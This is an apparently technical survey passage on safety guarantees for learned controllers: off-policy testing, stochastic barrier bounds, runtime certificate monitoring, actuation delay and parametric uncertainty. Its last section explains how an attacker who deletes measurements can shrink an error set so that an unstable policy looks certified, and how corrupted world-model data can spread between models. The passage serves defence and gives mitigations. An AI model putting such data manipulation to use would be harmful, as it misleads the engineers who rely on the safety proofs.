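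Dejavu tests each new policy on data from the policy already running, which must be safe. It weights the recorded costs to estimate the new policy's cost. If the new policy takes a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old policy took it with probability 0.5, that step contributes a factor of 1.2. The weight of each cost is the product of these factors up to that step. Twenty such steps give a weight of 38, so the estimate becomes very noisy when the two policies differ a lot. The method therefore trains new policies to stay close to the old one.

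From the weighted costs, Dejavu computes an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and deploys the policy only if the bound is below the limit. The bound is valid however long data collection continues, so the engineers can stop as soon as a policy passes. To cover many updates, the method divides the permitted failure probability $\alpha$ into the shares

$$\frac{\alpha}{2},\ \frac{\alpha}{6},\ \frac{\alpha}{12},\ \dots,$$

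which add up to $\alpha$ however many there are. After a policy passes, the next test can reuse the share that its test held. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.075, and the initial policy had a separate failure probability of 0.025. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was therefore at most 10%.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. A bad simulator produces policies that perform worse in reality than in simulation, and these policies either fail the test or need more data to pass. This removes the hardest assumption in the simulator methods described earlier, where a difference between the simulator and the robot could invalidate the bound.

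The real system must still stay the same. "Lifetime" refers to the sequence of updates, not the ageing of the machine. A policy that passes while the motor is new can become unsafe when the motor weakens, even if nobody updates anything. After a new policy fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs for the next one, and some of those runs may predate the wear. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that they assume fixed dynamics and independent runs, and leave changing systems to future work.

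Dejavu met its safety guarantee on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators, and earned more reward than SPiDR. A method that trained directly on the target system earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. The "real" systems in these tests were also simulations. Like SPiDR's guarantee, Dejavu's limits expected cost, so an individual run could still include a collision.

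### Noise without a bound

Bounded randomness only requires a larger error set. If random noise of up to 0.1 affects every step of the scalar system, the total error is at most 0.3 on $|x| \le 1$. With $W = [-0.3,\,0.3]$, the interval $|x| \le 1$ is still invariant, and the state eventually settles within 0.6 of zero.

If Gaussian noise pushes the error outside $W$ with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that the error stays inside $W$ for 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To raise this to 95%, the designer needs a set $W$ that the error falls outside with probability about 0.00005 at each step.

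If the noise is unbounded, no controller can keep the system in a bounded set forever. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example $x' = u + d$, where $d$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the state must stay within $|x| < 1$. Even the best action, $u = 0$, fails with a probability of about 32% at each step, and the chance of at least one failure in ten steps is 98%. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) therefore uses the *K-step exit probability*, the probability that the system leaves the safe set within $K$ steps.

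An error outside $W$ is usually much more common than a real failure. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects the scalar system. The largest error set that keeps $|x| \le 1$ invariant is $\pm 0.5$. The model's error can use up to 0.2 of this, which leaves 0.3, or three standard deviations, for the noise. The probability that the noise stays within this limit for 1,000 steps is only about 7%, and the designer can guarantee safety with no more confidence than that. But the real loop is $x' = 0.7x$ plus noise, and from $x = 0$ the chance that the state leaves the interval in 1,000 steps is less than one in a billion.

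A better proof keeps the worst-case bound for the modelling error and treats only the noise as random. Let $V$ be a function of the state that is never negative and whose expected value rises by at most $c$ per step. A version of Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

$$P(V \text{ reaches } \ell \text{ within } K \text{ steps}) \le \frac{V(x_0) + cK}{\ell}.$$

For the scalar system, one can use $V(x) = e^{20x^2}$, which is 1 at the centre and about 485 million at $|x| = 1$. Even if the modelling error takes its worst value in $\pm 0.2$ at every step, the expected value of $V$ rises by at most about 13,300 per step. The probability of leaving the interval within 1,000 steps is therefore at most 2.7%, so the same assumptions now guarantee a 97% probability of staying inside, instead of 7%.

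*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces such methods back to Kushner's work in 1967. Cosner and colleagues improve the bound for cases where large surprises are impossible. Let $h$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and suppose its expected value never falls. If $h$ can drop at most $\delta$ below its expected value in one step, and its variance per step is at most $\sigma^2$, the exit probability is at most

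$$\left(\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda+\xi^2}\right)^{\lambda+\xi^2} e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h_0}{\delta},\quad \xi^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 K}{\delta^2},$$

where $h_0$ is the initial margin. For $h_0 = 5$, $\delta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, this gives about 0.3%. Ville's inequality gives 50% if $h$ can never exceed 10. A worst-case proof has to allow $h$ to drop by 1 at every step, so the margin could be gone after five steps.

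The better bound assumes that surprises are random and average zero. If an unnoticed bias in the model makes $h$ fall by 0.1 per step on average, it uses up the margin of 5 after 50 steps, and the 0.3% figure no longer holds.

### Monitoring a claim about averages

Probabilistic claims are harder to check during operation, because a single large error doesn't disprove them. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, accumulate evidence over many steps. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and doesn't rise on average while the system runs. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most $B(x_0)$. (For Gaussian noise and a bounded set, the certificate has to allow a small rise per step, and Cao and colleagues say that their method extends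 to this case.)

The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. When $B$ changes by $\Delta B$, the monitor multiplies the score by $1 + \lambda\,\Delta B$. It chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ based on earlier changes. If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't rise on average, and an alarm set to go off at 20 has at most a 5% chance of doing so during a run, even though the monitor checks the score after every step.

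An alarm means that the data contradict the certificate, not that the system is about to fail. Cao and colleagues also point out that the system can move towards danger without triggering one. An alarm can come too late even when the certificate is badly wrong. The score must not become negative, so $\lambda$ can be at most $1/B$. If $B$ only rises, the score can't grow by a larger factor than $B$ does. For a run that starts at $B = 0.1$, the score can't reach 20 until $B$ reaches 2, and the system may already have left the safe set at $B = 1$. When $B$ goes up and down, the monitor can do better by setting $\lambda$ to zero while $B$ falls.

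Cao and colleagues also used the monitor to trigger a predefined intervention for a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions. This reduced the number of unsafe runs and took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### An action that arrives one step late

Now suppose the scalar system has neither wear nor noise, but each action takes effect one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_{t-1} = 1.2x_t - 0.5x_{t-1}.$$

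The model still assumes that the action takes effect immediately, so the error is $0.7x_t - 0.5x_{t-1}$. If both states lie in $|x| \le 1$, its magnitude can reach 1.2. With $W = [-1.2,\,1.2]$, the smallest invariant interval is $|x| \le 2.4$, and the proof fails.

The real loop is stable, because its deviations shrink to about 0.71 times their size per step on average, but it can still violate the guarantee that $|x| \le 1$. If it starts at $x = 1$ with no earlier action waiting to take effect, the state rises to 1.2, then falls to 0.94 and 0.53, and converges to zero.

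The error set is so large because the error depends on something missing from the state. At $x_t = 1$, the error is 0.2 if the previous state was 1, and 1.2 if it was $-1$. The error set has to contain both values, and the proof allows them in any order, including many orders the real loop can't produce.

The designer can fix this by adding the pending action $p$ to the state. The model becomes $x' = x + p$ and $p' = u$, and the error is again only $0.2x$. With the original $W$, the proof now shows that a run starting in $|x| \le 0.8$ with no pending action stays within $|x| \le 1$. The true limit on the starting $|x|$ is about 0.83, so the proven bound is only slightly conservative.

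The robot arm of Liu, Schürmann and Althoff showed the same effect on hardware, where only the models that included the delay led to stable controllers. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports a related result from field tests of a robot boat that collects floating waste. A better model of how the motors respond improved the policy's robustness more than a better model of the sensor noise did. The paper warns against generalising this ranking to other tasks and recommends testing each component separately to find the errors that affect the policy most.

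### Uncertain parameters in place of an error set

An additive error set also discards structure when the error comes from a wrong coefficient. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, keep this structure for linear systems. The true system is $x' = Ax + Bu + w$, where $w$ is a bounded external disturbance. The designer has estimates of $A$ and $B$ and separate bounds $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ on their errors. The modelling error is then

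$$\Delta_A x + \Delta_B u,$$

which shrinks as the state and action approach zero. According to Dean and colleagues, other methods treat this uncertainty as a bounded disturbance "for computational efficiency".

If the original scalar system also has an external disturbance of at most 0.1, with $\varepsilon_A = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_B = 0$, an additive error set has to be $\pm 0.3$. The state then eventually settles within $0.3/(1-0.5) = 0.6$.

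Dean and colleagues instead calculate how much every past disturbance contributes to the current state. Under the model, these contributions add up to a factor of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. The error in $A$ feeds at most 0.2 times the state back into the system as a further disturbance, which adds up to a fraction $\tau = 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ of the original one. That disturbance causes another one in turn, so the total factor is

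$$1 + \tau + \tau^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\tau} \approx 1.67.$$

Starting from zero, the state therefore stays within $0.1 \times 2 \times 1.67 = 0.33$. This bound equals the worst case for the real loop, $x' = 0.7x + w$. Their theorem extends this idea to systems with many coordinates. If the optimisation finds a controller with $\tau < 1$ that satisfies the enlarged constraints, and a similar condition for stability holds, the controller is stable and safe on the true system.

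A designer who also knows the sign of the coefficient's error can certify more policies. If $\Delta_A$ lies between 0 and 0.2, the policy $u = -2x$ multiplies $x$ by a factor between $-1$ and $-0.8$, so $|x| \le 1$ is invariant. The designer could not certify this policy from either the constant error set or the bound $|w| \le 0.2|x|$.

Parametric bounds, however, depend on the model having the right form. In the delay example, suppose the current state is 0 and the previous one was 1. The current action is also 0, so a parametric bound with no external disturbance term gives an error of zero. But the delayed action moves the state to $-0.5$. An additive error set of $\pm 1.2$ is crude, but it contains this error. A sensible compromise is to use parameters for the errors the designer understands and a small additive set for the rest.

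Dean and colleagues state that safety is impossible to guarantee without some initial estimates and error bounds. Their method improves the estimates by adding small random variations to the actions of a safe controller. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) likewise starts from a known set of possible models. The method in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) meets its constraints with a chosen probability at every step while it learns. The total performance lost to learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

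### Deliberate interference

A worst-case proof holds for every sequence of errors in $W$, so it still holds when an attacker adds to the error, provided that the total error stays in $W$. But an error set measured under normal conditions may be too small to include the error an attacker adds. In the scalar example, the modelling error already reaches 0.2 at $|x| = 1$, so if an attacker can add up to 0.1 per step, the designer needs $W = [-0.3,\,0.3]$. The proof also stops applying if the attacker can push the system out of the region of validity.

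The proof gives no protection if the attacker can influence the data that determine $W$. Suppose the attacker removes all measurements with $|x| > 0.5$ from the scalar system's records, leaving a largest error of 0.1. With $W = [-0.1,\,0.1]$, the weak policy $u = -0.1x$ appears to keep the state within $|x| \le 1$, since $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$. The actual state grows by 10% a step. The calculation is correct, so rechecking the proof wouldn't reveal that $W$ is too small.

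The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks for learned world models. Corrupted training data can distort both the predicted dynamics and the predicted cost of unsafe actions. If engineers use a corrupted model to generate training data for other models, the corruption can spread to them. Using a world model as a safety checker is also risky, because a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified.

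Liu and colleagues recommend recording where data come from and auditing the feedback a system learns from. For an error set, a sensible further step is to repeat some of the measurements independently, including some near the edge of the region. A runtime check can also help, unless it relies on a sensor the attacker controls.
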